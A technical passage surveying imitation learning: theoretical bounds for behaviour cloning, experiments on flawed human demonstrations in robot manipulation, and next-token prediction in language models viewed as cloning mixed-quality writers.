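Suppose a learner has a million policies to choose from, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, and that a drive earns 1 if the passenger arrives safely and 0 otherwise. Then log(N/δ) is 16.8, so D² is at most 0.034. The clone's success rate is at most 3.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, or 14 points by Foster and colleagues' formula. These bounds are the same whether a drive involves 100 decisions or 10,000. Squaring the number of policies to a trillion raises the 3.4-point bound to only 6.1 points.

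This doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which an error rate of 0.01 could lead to a loss of 100. A clone with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 decisions makes at least one error in 63% of episodes. It would have practically no chance of agreeing with the demonstrator throughout 1,000 demonstrations, so the demonstrator's policy would fit the data far better. The quadratic bound is correct for such a clone, but training by maximum likelihood on this much data would almost never produce it.

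### Demonstrators who act at random

A demonstrator who acts differently on different visits to the same state is harder to copy, because you can't learn from one visit what the demonstrator does there. In general, the imitation gap is at most R times the Hellinger distance D, instead of R times D². With the same million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, D is at most 0.18, so the guarantee weakens from 3.4 percentage points to 18. Bringing it back to 3.4 would take about 30,000 demonstrations.

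Foster and colleagues found that much depends on whether the random choices matter. Their bound is the sum of two terms, of order

√( σ² log(N/δ) / n ) and R log(n) · log(N/δ) / n

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. It is the average squared difference between the reward expected before and after each choice, summed over the episode. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal success has σ² = 0, so only the second term remains, and it shrinks almost as fast as the bound for a predictable driver. At a junction where braking earns 1 and not braking earns 0, the driver who brakes correctly seven times in ten has σ² = 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

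The demonstrator's competence therefore makes copying easier. A demonstrator who always chooses a best action can only vary between equally good ones, so σ² is zero. Syed and Schapire had already found a similar effect. Their bounds assume a deterministic clone with an error rate of at most ε at each step, and rewards of at most 1 per decision. For any demonstrator, the imitation gap is at most 2√ε·H². If Δ is the demonstrator gap, the imitation gap is also at most 4εH³ + Δ. When Δ is small, this second bound shrinks much faster as ε falls.

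With H = 100, neither bound is informative unless the error rate is below 1 in 40,000. At an error rate of 1 in 400,000, the bounds are 32 and 10 + Δ. Syed and Schapire conclude that users who know their expert is good can collect far fewer demonstrations.

### When the horizon disappears

For Foster and colleagues' bound not to depend on the horizon H, the policy class must contain the demonstrator's policy (realisability), and neither the limit on total reward nor the size of the class can grow with H. The table shows how the bound for a predictable demonstrator grows with H when the number of demonstrations is fixed.

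| Policy class | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy at every step | no growth | in proportion to H |
| Separate policy for each step | in proportion to H | in proportion to H² |

Using a separate policy for each step weakens the guarantee because the learner has to make a new choice every time. With a million candidates for each of 100 steps, log(N/δ) is about 1,385. A thousand demonstrations then give a bound of 2.8 on D², which is uninformative because D² can never exceed 2.

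Neural networks usually use the same weights at every step, so the first row is the common case. In that case, asking the expert more questions doesn't help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner, interactive or not, has an imitation gap of at least a constant times H/n. DAgger can still do better when each step has its own policy and mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice too, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

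They varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 in their experiments. The imitation gap hardly changed for a simulated walking figure and shrank somewhat for an Atari game. The gap grew with H when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the more complex network that longer sequences require. The clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator in these tests, so realisability held by design.

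### When the class does not contain the expert

Realisability can fail, for example, when a small network copies a large one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) find that minimising log loss can then produce a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is larger than that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with H, even with unlimited data.

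Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 recorded drives of 100 decisions each, and two candidate policies. Policy A matches the demonstrator perfectly in 999 drives. In the other drive, the demonstrator is reacting to a siren that is not in the policy's input, and A gives each of his actions a probability of 1%. Policy B is slightly uncertain in every drive and has a 67% chance of repeating all 100 of the demonstrator's actions.

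A is clearly the better copy, but its log loss on the siren drive is 100 × 4.6, or about 460, while B's loss over all 1,000 drives is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. Minimising log loss therefore selects B, even though B departs from the demonstrator in a third of all drives. If each drive had only 10 decisions, A's loss would be 46 and A would be selected.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor is at most of order H·log W if the learner adds a form of cross-validation. W is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and a candidate policy's probability for it, which is 100 for policy A.

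A different estimator can keep the factor constant for any horizon. It compares policies in pairs, giving each whole demonstration a score between −1 and 1, so no single drive can decide the outcome. Policy A would lose 1 point to policy B on the siren drive and gain about 0.1 on each of the other 999. The method has to search for a policy that scores well against every other policy in the class, which makes it impractical for large networks.

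Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step loses a factor proportional to H in the worst case. In their construction, the best policy is at a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the demonstrator's, so the error is tiny even after multiplying by H. They leave open whether the same happens with larger mismatches. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with H for a simple type of language model.

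### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a predictable demonstrator requires the clone to choose exactly the same actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is practically impossible for continuous actions such as a steering angle. In their example, a learner with n samples can predict the right number to within about 1/n but almost never exactly, so its error rate is 100% when only exact matches count. The simulated walking figure also has continuous actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly explain why its imitation gap stayed flat.

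For continuous actions, what can be guaranteed depends on whether small errors shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues base their proof on pairs of machines. In one such pair, each machine has two measurements, x and y, and a controller can add any amount to either.

| | Next x without control | Next y without control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.3x + 0.6y |
| Machine 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y | 0.6y |

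Both machines are stable, meaning any disturbance eventually dies out if nobody touches the controls. Each machine's expert brings x to zero in one step and lets y shrink by 40% per step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, then x stays at zero and the recordings from the two machines are identical, with the expert subtracting 0.3y from x in both.

The clone also learns to subtract 0.3y. It needs a rule for when x isn't zero, such as adding a·x, but the recordings contain no information about this. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x on machine 1 and (−0.95 + a)x on machine 2. Errors die out only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, and no value of a satisfies this for both machines. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, an error in x grows by 7.5% per step on either machine. After 100 steps, an error of 0.001 has grown to 1.4. Machine 1 was stable only because y counteracted x,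 and the clone removes this effect by copying the expert.

Their main theorem covers smooth, stable systems with smooth, predictable experts. It applies to every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy, with or without a fixed amount of random noise. For some of these systems, the clone's loss when it acts exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, and is about 130 at H = 100. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor can grow like 2^H, and no type of policy avoids this.

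In simulations of such a stable system, the squared-error clone got worse at controlling it with more training, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random noise did better than any learned policy, because the system settles down when nothing pushes it consistently. A generative policy did better than the squared-error clone, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. While carrying out those actions, it doesn't react to x, so the system's own stability can reduce the error.

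The expert in these simulations was predictable, so the generative policy's advantage cannot have come from representing several good options. Whatever did produce the advantage may partly explain why the generative policies in *Much Ado About Noising* stayed ahead even with a predictable expert.

Better coverage also solves the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. In the example, recordings with various values of x would show the clone which machine it was controlling, while more recordings with x = 0 would not help.

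### The guarantee is also a ceiling

All these bounds compare the clone with its demonstrator. Only Syed and Schapire's bound uses the best achievable reward, through Δ, and it too limits how far the clone falls short of the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator in the million-policy example gets the passenger there safely in 60% of drives, while the best possible policy would manage 95%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the clone departs from the demonstrator in at most 3.4% of drives, so its success rate must lie between 56.6% and 63.4%. This bound limits how much better the clone can be than the demonstrator, as well as how much worse. With 100,000 demonstrations, the range narrows to between 59.97% and 60.03%, and the clone still fails in about two drives out of five. DAgger doesn't solve this problem, because the additional answers it collects come from the same driver.

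Sriraman and colleagues consider a good driver who has occasional random lapses. They prove that the number of recordings needed to match the same driver without the lapses can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The proof of the guarantee relies on good faith when it treats the demonstrations as independent samples of what the demonstrator does in the conditions the clone will face. The contributor who leaves out every road with a guardrail breaks this assumption. The formula would still give 3.4 percentage points, but that figure would apply only to roads like those in the recordings.

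## Flawed human demonstrators in robot learning, 2018 to 2026

Modern robot learning needs more demonstrations than one skilled person can easily record. In 2018, Stanford researchers introduced RoboTurk, a platform for controlling robot arms remotely, and many later datasets pool recordings from several operators. These operators include both experts and beginners, so the quality of the demonstrations varies from one recording to the next. The effect of poor demonstrations on a clone also depends on what the operators do badly.

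### Slips, slowness, habits and mixtures

Suppose an operator has to put a nut down at a marked point. Each recorded position is the right one plus a constant bias b and a random slip with standard deviation σ. Least squares fits the average of n such recordings, and the expected squared error of that average is

b² + σ²/n

*Random slips* affect only σ, so more recordings reduce their effect. If the slips are typically 3 mm, the average of 100 recordings is typically off by 0.3 mm. A *consistent bad habit* is the bias b, which more recordings do not reduce.

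*Slowness* is a flaw only if time matters. Suppose one operator moves the arm 10 mm per decision and another moves it 5 mm. To cover half a metre, the fast operator makes 50 decisions and the slow one 100. A clone of the slow operator follows the right path but takes twice as long. If a clone is trained on both operators, the slow one has more influence, because the log loss has a term for every decision. With one recording from each, least squares gives a step of (50 × 10 + 100 × 5)/150, or 6.7 mm, which is closer to the slow operator's step.

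A *mixture of operators* can be hard to copy even if each of them is competent. A clone with a single output averages their strategies, as it did at the obstacle in the road. A clone that can represent several strategies may still switch plans halfway through, because the current state doesn't always show which plan it was following. A clone with a memory of its recent movements is more likely to stick to one plan.

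### Six operators with known skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a dataset that made it possible to measure the effect of operator skill. It contains recordings from six people who controlled simulated robot arms through RoboTurk, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced (labelled Better), two adequate (Okay) and two inexperienced (Worse). In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

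They trained an ordinary clone, which sees only the current state, and a recurrent one, which also remembers recent states. On Square, the success rates were:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary clone | Recurrent clone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 Okay | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 Better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 Better and 100 Worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the Worse demonstrations to the Better ones made the ordinary clone less successful and the recurrent clone more successful. How harmful a demonstration is therefore depends partly on the learner. The recurrent clone still did worse with demonstrations of mixed skill than with 200 from a single experienced operator, with which it reached 84.0%.

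These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best success rate from any point in training, and finding that point requires repeatedly testing the policy in the simulator. When Mandlekar and colleagues instead chose the policy with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, or the final policy, success rates were 10% to 100% lower.

### What a Worse demonstration is worth

Robomimic's comparisons use equal numbers of demonstrations, so they don't show how many extra demonstrations would make up for inexperienced operators. They also use a single time limit, so a slow success counts as a failure. In November 2026, Guo, Ren and colleagues addressed both problems in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using robomimic's two Better and two Worse operators. They trained 768 recurrent clones on Square and 216 on Can, each on 10 to 100 demonstrations, and varied the share that came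 from Worse operators. Each clone attempted the task from 100 starting positions. An attempt lasted up to 200 seconds and stopped at the first success, so the researchers could score the same attempts under different time limits.

They found that success rises with the number of demonstrations N roughly as

log(successes / failures) = c + β log N

where c depends on who recorded the demonstrations. If an all-Worse set has to be k times as large as an all-Better set to reach the same success rate, then

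log k = (c_Better − c_Worse) / β

They call k the *data multiple* and average it over the sizes they tested, because the lines for sets with Worse demonstrations were somewhat less steep on Square.

| Task | Data multiple within 25 seconds | Data multiple within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Can | 1.88 | 1.61 |

On robomimic's Square task, clones trained on about 62 Worse demonstrations succeed as often as clones trained on 40 Better ones when they have 25 seconds to finish, which is robomimic's limit. When they have 100 seconds, 44 Worse demonstrations are enough. With 100 demonstrations, extending the limit raised the success rate from 35% to 52% for clones trained only on Worse demonstrations, and from 55% to 57% for clones trained only on Better ones. Training on Worse demonstrations therefore lowered success on Square mostly because it made the clones slower.

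The clones copied their operators' pace. A Worse demonstration of Square lasts 1.93 times as long as a Better one on average, and 13 of the 100 Worse demonstrations run past 25 seconds, so even a perfect copy of one of those 13 would fail. Among successes that needed only one grasp, the all-Worse clones took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish. Hesitation explains little of the difference, since removing the moments when the arm was almost still lowers the ratio of the demonstrations' lengths only from 1.93 to 1.81.

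On Can, the longer time limit removed only about a quarter of the gap, measured as log k, so the Worse operators must have had other flaws there. On Square, slowness is still a disadvantage if the robot has a lot of work to do, because even with 100 seconds per attempt, the all-Worse clones had 26% fewer successes per hour of running time.

Mixing the operators raised the number of demonstrations needed by more than the lower value of Worse demonstrations accounts for. A half-and-half set had to be about 1.38 times as large as an all-Better one. If a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a Better one, the average demonstration in the half-and-half set is worth 0.82, and the set should have to be only 1.22 times as large. The actual requirement was 13% higher than that. Late finishes don't explain the excess, which was 13% to 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. The greater influence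 of slow operators doesn't explain it either. Worse demonstrations supplied 66% of the training sequences in the half-and-half sets, but an excess of 14% remained when Guo and colleagues retrained the clones with every demonstration counting equally.

With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the half-and-half clones succeeded in 47% of attempts, less often than the all-Worse clones. Even mixing the two Better operators lowered success. With 40 demonstrations, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for clones of a single Better operator as for clones trained on both. Reviewers of cloning work on cranes, flight simulators and pole balancing in the 1990s had likewise found that the best clones came from one person's recordings.

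The data multiple also affects how much an inexperienced operator's time is worth. Replacing Better demonstrations of Square with Worse ones requires 1.55 times as many, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record, which triples the total recording time. The switch therefore saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. If success within 100 seconds is good enough, the threshold rises to 47% of that pay.

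If a company already has 40 Better demonstrations, adding 40 Worse ones improves the clone as much as adding 18.4 Better ones would. The threshold for the Worse operators' pay therefore falls to 24% of the Better operators' pay, or 35% with the longer limit. Worse demonstrations that had already been paid for were worth keeping, because adding an equal number of them to a Better set raised success at all four sizes tested. All these figures come from four people and two simulated tasks, and other beginners may have different weaknesses.

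### Filtering, weighting and ranking

Researchers have also tried to make better use of flawed recordings by changing the training objective. Every such method needs information beyond the recorded states and actions to replace the assumption that the demonstrator is competent.

*Filtering* keeps only the successful episodes and maximises the usual sum of log π(action | state) over them. The outside information is a record of which episodes succeeded. With plenty of data, the clone approaches

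P(action | state, success) = P(action | state) · P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

Suppose an operator grasps a nut by its handle in 60% of attempts and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other 40%, the operator grasps the rim and succeeds in 30%. The handle grasp then appears in 82% of the successful episodes, so a clone trained only on those episodes succeeds in 79% of attempts, compared with 66% for the operator. Filtering makes good actions more common, but it keeps bad actions that happened to work. It also keeps slow successes, unless the definition of success includes a time limit.

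Filtering is still in use. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) provides 50 demonstrations for each of 12 real-robot tasks, and 239 to 300 attempts per task by policies trained on those demonstrations. Each attempt has an outcome label that researchers can use for filtering. Only 3.4% of the attempts have the intermediate label "suboptimal", so the labels mostly separate success from failure.

*Weighting* keeps every example but counts some more than others. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that a share α of the data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. For each state and action, a *confidence score* r gives the probability that the optimal policy produced it. By Bayes' rule, multiplying each example by r/α turns the mixture into the optimal policy's data. They applied these weights to GAIL, but behaviour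 cloning can use them too, by maximising

the sum of (r/α) · log π(action | state)

Suppose two drivers each make half of the recorded decisions at junctions where they must give way. The good driver always brakes and the other brakes 40% of the time, so 70% of the recorded decisions are to brake. A decision to brake came from the good driver with probability 0.5/0.7, and a decision to drive through came from the other driver. Weighting each decision by the probability that the good driver made it gives braking a share of 0.7 × (0.5/0.7) / 0.5 = 1, so the clone always brakes.

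The outside information here is the confidence scores, which Wu and colleagues expect to get from people who can judge the task even if they can't perform it well. In their experiments, only 20% of the examples had scores, which their methods used to learn from the rest as well. Several simulated robots learned nearly optimal behaviour although only about a third of the data came from an optimal policy. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on the one task where they tried it. But a classifier trained on the demonstration data stood in for the human judges, and random noise is an easier test than a judge who consistently prefers the wrong style.

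Later methods tried to estimate confidence in the demonstrations without human scores. Wang and colleagues point out that when most of the demonstrations are poor, these methods tend to give the poor ones higher confidence. Such methods therefore again have to assume that the demonstrators are mostly competent.

*Ranking* aims to do better than every demonstration. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, begin with demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and R is the total for a stretch of a demonstration. For each pair of stretches, the loss is

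−log [ e^(R_better) / (e^(R_better) + e^(R_worse)) ]

If the network gives the better stretch a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the difference between the totals lowers the loss. A reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstrator look optimal in inverse reinforcement learning, does not reproduce any of the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

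Suppose demonstrations ranked from worst to best show a simulated animal running 10, 20 and 30 metres. A reward for each metre fits this ranking, and is also higher for running 60 metres than 30. On simulated running tasks and Atari games, the best policy found this way often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. However, a reward that stopped growing at 30 metres would fit the ranking equally well, so success depends on the network that learns the reward extending the pattern correctly. Brown and colleagues found that it usually did. One drawback is that the learner has to practise, which behaviour cloning does not require.

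### Keeping the failures and labelling them

In 2025 and 2026, some of the largest robot models learned from flawed episodes without discarding or down-weighting them. These vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. During training they also receive a label describing how good the behaviour was, and at run time the user asks for good behaviour.

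*π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a method called RECAP. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP first trains a network on the recordings to estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy usually does in that state. It then trains the policy by supervised learning, with an extra input that marks each action as good or not. In tests on 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a version of RECAP that marks an action as good if its advantage is in the top 30%. The outside information is the reward used to estimate the advantages.

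Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, put the labels in the written prompt. Their data include failed episodes, clumsy successes and attempts by earlier models. People gave episodes a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes, and the length of each episode supplied a label for speed. The objective is still approximately maximum likelihood:

maximise the average of log π(actions | observations, instruction, labels)

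At run time the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of episodes for the task reached. The speed setting deals with slowness directly, and the labels can also help the model distinguish different ways of working. A version trained without the labels did worse on every task in the comparison, most clearly in successes per hour.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy conditioned on quality 5 would be the same as one trained only on the episodes with that score. Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from what the network learns from the other episodes, such as how objects move or what to do in states that good operators rarely reach.

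Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a controlled comparison, *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They trained three models on the same 5,000 simulated demonstrations by people of varying skill, then fine-tuned them on 24 other tasks. They scored each episode by the share of time spent making progress, then tried filtering out the worse half, giving more weight to better examples, and adding a quality label to the instruction.

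With labels for whole episodes and the better measure of progress, success rose from 57.4% to 58.0% for one model, from 5.1% to 8.8% for another and from 25.8% to 27.8% for the third. For the third model, filtering did better than labels in every matched comparison. In repeated training with different random seeds, labels beat plain behaviour cloning in six of nine runs, tied in one and lost in two. On a real robot, labels raised success from 31.7% to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 attempts.

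### Planting defects to test the scores

Labelling a large dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers have proposed many automatic scores for picking out bad demonstrations. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven of them by planting defects in 40% of the demonstrations of a simple simulated task, in which an arm carries an object to a goal. The subtle defects were shaky movements, a rapid tremor, recordings cut short and detours. In the other defect, the gripper opened early at a decisive moment and dropped the object.

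The table gives results for four of the scores. *Detection* is the probability that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the success rate, in the early-release test, of a clone trained on the demonstrations that the score kept.

| Score | Detection: subtle defects | Detection: early release | Success: early release |
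|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual action statistics (isolation forest) | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Distance from similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No filtering | – | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | – | – | 62.7% |

Only the two scores that measured where the arm went, as well as how it moved, could detect the early release. Only one of them clearly improved the clone, closing less than half of the gap. The smoothness score gave higher ratings to the demonstrations that dropped the object. Bedi's explanation is that the subtle defects act like random slips, while the early release acts like a bad habit.

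When the defects were subtle, filtering by isolation forest raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% achieved with perfect filtering. But filtering by the smoothness score, which could not detect these defects, raised it to 70.0%. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so much of the improvement may be luck.

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, then used a more realistic simulator and planted early releases in 64 of 80 demonstrations. A clone trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, and one trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations succeeded in 93.3%. The score that best detected the defect (0.80) measured the time at which the gripper opened, but filtering with it produced a clone that succeeded in only 13.3% of attempts. A score that compared each path with the average clean path detected the defect less well (0.64),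 but filtering with it produced a clone that succeeded in 90.0%.

This result is surprising because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean. Filtering with each score left 60, so at least 44 of those were defective. Perhaps the clone was close to a threshold where removing a few more early releases is enough to keep the gripper closed. That would also explain why success with some of the scores varied enormously between training runs. The score that did well also required a set of clean demonstrations for comparison, which most users would not have.

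The same audit found a flaw in how researchers test such scores. The defective episodes ran to the 500-step time limit, while successful ones ended after about 325 steps. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly, largely because the episodes differed in length. After Bedi cut all the episodes to 324 steps, isolation forest fell from 1.00 to 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

Demonstration length may also matter in a more encouraging study of real beginners. For *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot arm to open a microwave, with 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Fine-tuning a large model on all of a participant's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%. Removing the 40% that scored worst on the metric raised it to 38%. On a dataset of Can demonstrations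 by 15 non-experts, removing half raised success from 31% to 86%, compared with 71% when people's quality labels were used to choose which to remove. On robomimic's Square task, where most of the operators were more skilled, the effect of removing demonstrations ranged from a gain of three percentage points to a loss of two.

The score is meant to measure jerky movement. It breaks the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and adds up the power at all of them. By Parseval's theorem, that total depends only on the sum of the squared positions and the number of time steps, so playing the same positions in a random order would not change it. If the score is calculated as described, it rises with the length of the recording and cannot detect jerkiness. It may work mainly by removing long demonstrations, which for beginners are often those with the most trial and error. The paper limits the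 method to honest mistakes, not deliberate attempts to fool the learner.

Other work confirms that finding bad demonstrations and improving the policy are different tasks. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a quality score kept the robomimic demonstrations with the best labels. But the best policies came from combining quality with an estimate of how much each demonstration influenced the policy's performance, and in other settings quality scores could make policies worse. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also estimates influence, using 20 known successes as a reference. Its test on 200 varied real-robot recordings, 67 of them failures, measures how accurately the method identifies the successes. Bedi's results suggest that this accuracy is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs.

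### How people differ from scripts

Bedi's clean demonstrations came from a scripted program, and results from such data often don't hold for human demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues found this with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without further practice. On a simple lifting task with machine-generated data of mixed quality, one such method succeeded in 91.3% of attempts and ordinary behaviour cloning in 65.3%. On the Square task with data from all six human operators, the same method succeeded in 14.0% of attempts and behaviour cloning in 52.7%.

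Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest three main differences between human and scripted demonstrations. Human demonstrations stay within a narrow range of paths, whereas researchers often add random noise to scripted ones. People also vary in more meaningful ways, such as how they grasp an object. And a person's next action depends on a plan, which the current state may not reveal. Bratko suspected the same problem in the 1990s, when a clone of a person balancing a pole moved differently from that person.

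To test these ideas, Park and Levine wrote scripts with human-like properties, such as occasional mistakes and recoveries. The scripts could generate practically unlimited data, yet policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on two simple tasks. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did far better. When the script chose a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on an earlier plan, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Dependence on a hidden plan therefore probably explains part of the difference.

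Memory did not reliably improve performance, although it had in robomimic. Giving the policy its last 25 states made its predictions more accurate but could make it perform worse. This may be because the policy learns to repeat its previous action, which is usually an accurate prediction but controls the robot poorly.

More data from the same script didn't always help. In one task, policies trained on 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000. Performance kept improving long after the loss on held-out data had begun to rise. Park and Levine can't fully explain this, but they suspect that a policy that overfits stays closer to paths it has seen, and so reaches fewer unfamiliar states.

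## Language models as imitators of imperfect text and teachers, 2022 to 2026

Language models are trained with the same objective that behaviour cloning uses for cars and robot arms, a sum of log probabilities. But while a robot usually learns from a handful of operators, a language model learns from text by millions of people, most of whom never meant to demonstrate anything, and often also from text written by other models.

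### The text so far and the next token

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the terms correspond as follows:

| Behaviour cloning | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition to the next state | Adding the token to the end of the text |
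| Demonstrator | Whoever wrote the text |
| Horizon H | The number of tokens to be written |

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". After "is", the state is the first five words and the demonstrated action is "Canberra". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.6, the log loss for this decision is 0.51. Adding up such terms gives the log-probability of the whole text:

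log P(text | prompt) = log π(token 1 | prompt) + log π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

For a language model, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the transition probabilities, which drop out of the objective for a car, are all 1.

Developers train language models by maximum likelihood in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from prompts paired with answers for it to imitate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the second stage as behaviour cloning and writes its loss as the average of −log π(answer | prompt). The prompts serve as starting states. If another model, called the teacher, wrote the answers, the process is a form of *distillation*.

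Errors build up differently in text than in driving because every token stays in the text, so a mistake remains part of the state until the end. A car that drifts and then returns to its lane, by contrast, is in almost the same state as a car that never drifted.

### Millions of writers who disagree

When many people have written the training text, the demonstrator's policy is a mixture of theirs. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write it as

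P(next token | text so far) = the sum, over writers i, of g(i | text so far) · πᵢ(next token | text so far)

where g is the probability that writer i is the one writing, given the text so far. A passage that begins like a geography textbook gives more weight to people who write geography textbooks, and they usually know that the capital of Australia isn't Sydney.

For a language model, the competence assumption is therefore that the people who write texts like the one it is continuing, weighted by how much they write, usually continue them well. That may be reasonable for a question that mainly specialists discuss, but not for a popular myth. Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on the purpose of the text. A novelist can competently give a character a false belief, but a clone that repeats the belief in answer to a factual question answers badly.

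Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Transcendence* (2024) that plain imitation of a mixture of demonstrators can't beat the best of them if they all face the same situations equally often. With unlimited data, the clone's distribution is the average of the demonstrators' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. If three chess players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, their clone finds it in 40%.

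### Voting by temperature

A clone can still do better than all its demonstrators if it doesn't sample directly from the distribution it has learned. Users of language models often set a *temperature* τ, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If a driver's clone brakes with probability 0.7 and continues with probability 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of braking to 0.84, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.9998. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely action, the same majority vote that produces the clean-up effect in cloned pilots.

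Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the first model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of the benefit came from large improvements in relatively few positions. This fits the idea that weak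 players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder. If they blunder in different positions, most of them will choose a better move in any given position, and a low temperature favours the majority's choice.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that this relation does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, as this explanation predicts. But the comparison covers only three datasets, and a small model that plays without seeing the board might reach its limit near 1500 whatever its training data. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

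### Scattered errors and specialists

Abreu and colleagues later tested this voting effect on facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in the model's pretraining data. They simulated writers who each knew a fixed share of the facts and believed random falsehoods about the rest. After training on text by 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always picked the most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual writers.

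When wrong answers are scattered, a vote can pick the right answer even if only one writer in five gives it. Suppose 20 of 100 writers give the right name and the other 80 choose at random among 100 wrong names. The most popular wrong name will probably get only three or four votes. At the junction there are only two actions, so every error is a vote for the same wrong action, and the right action needs more than half the votes to win.

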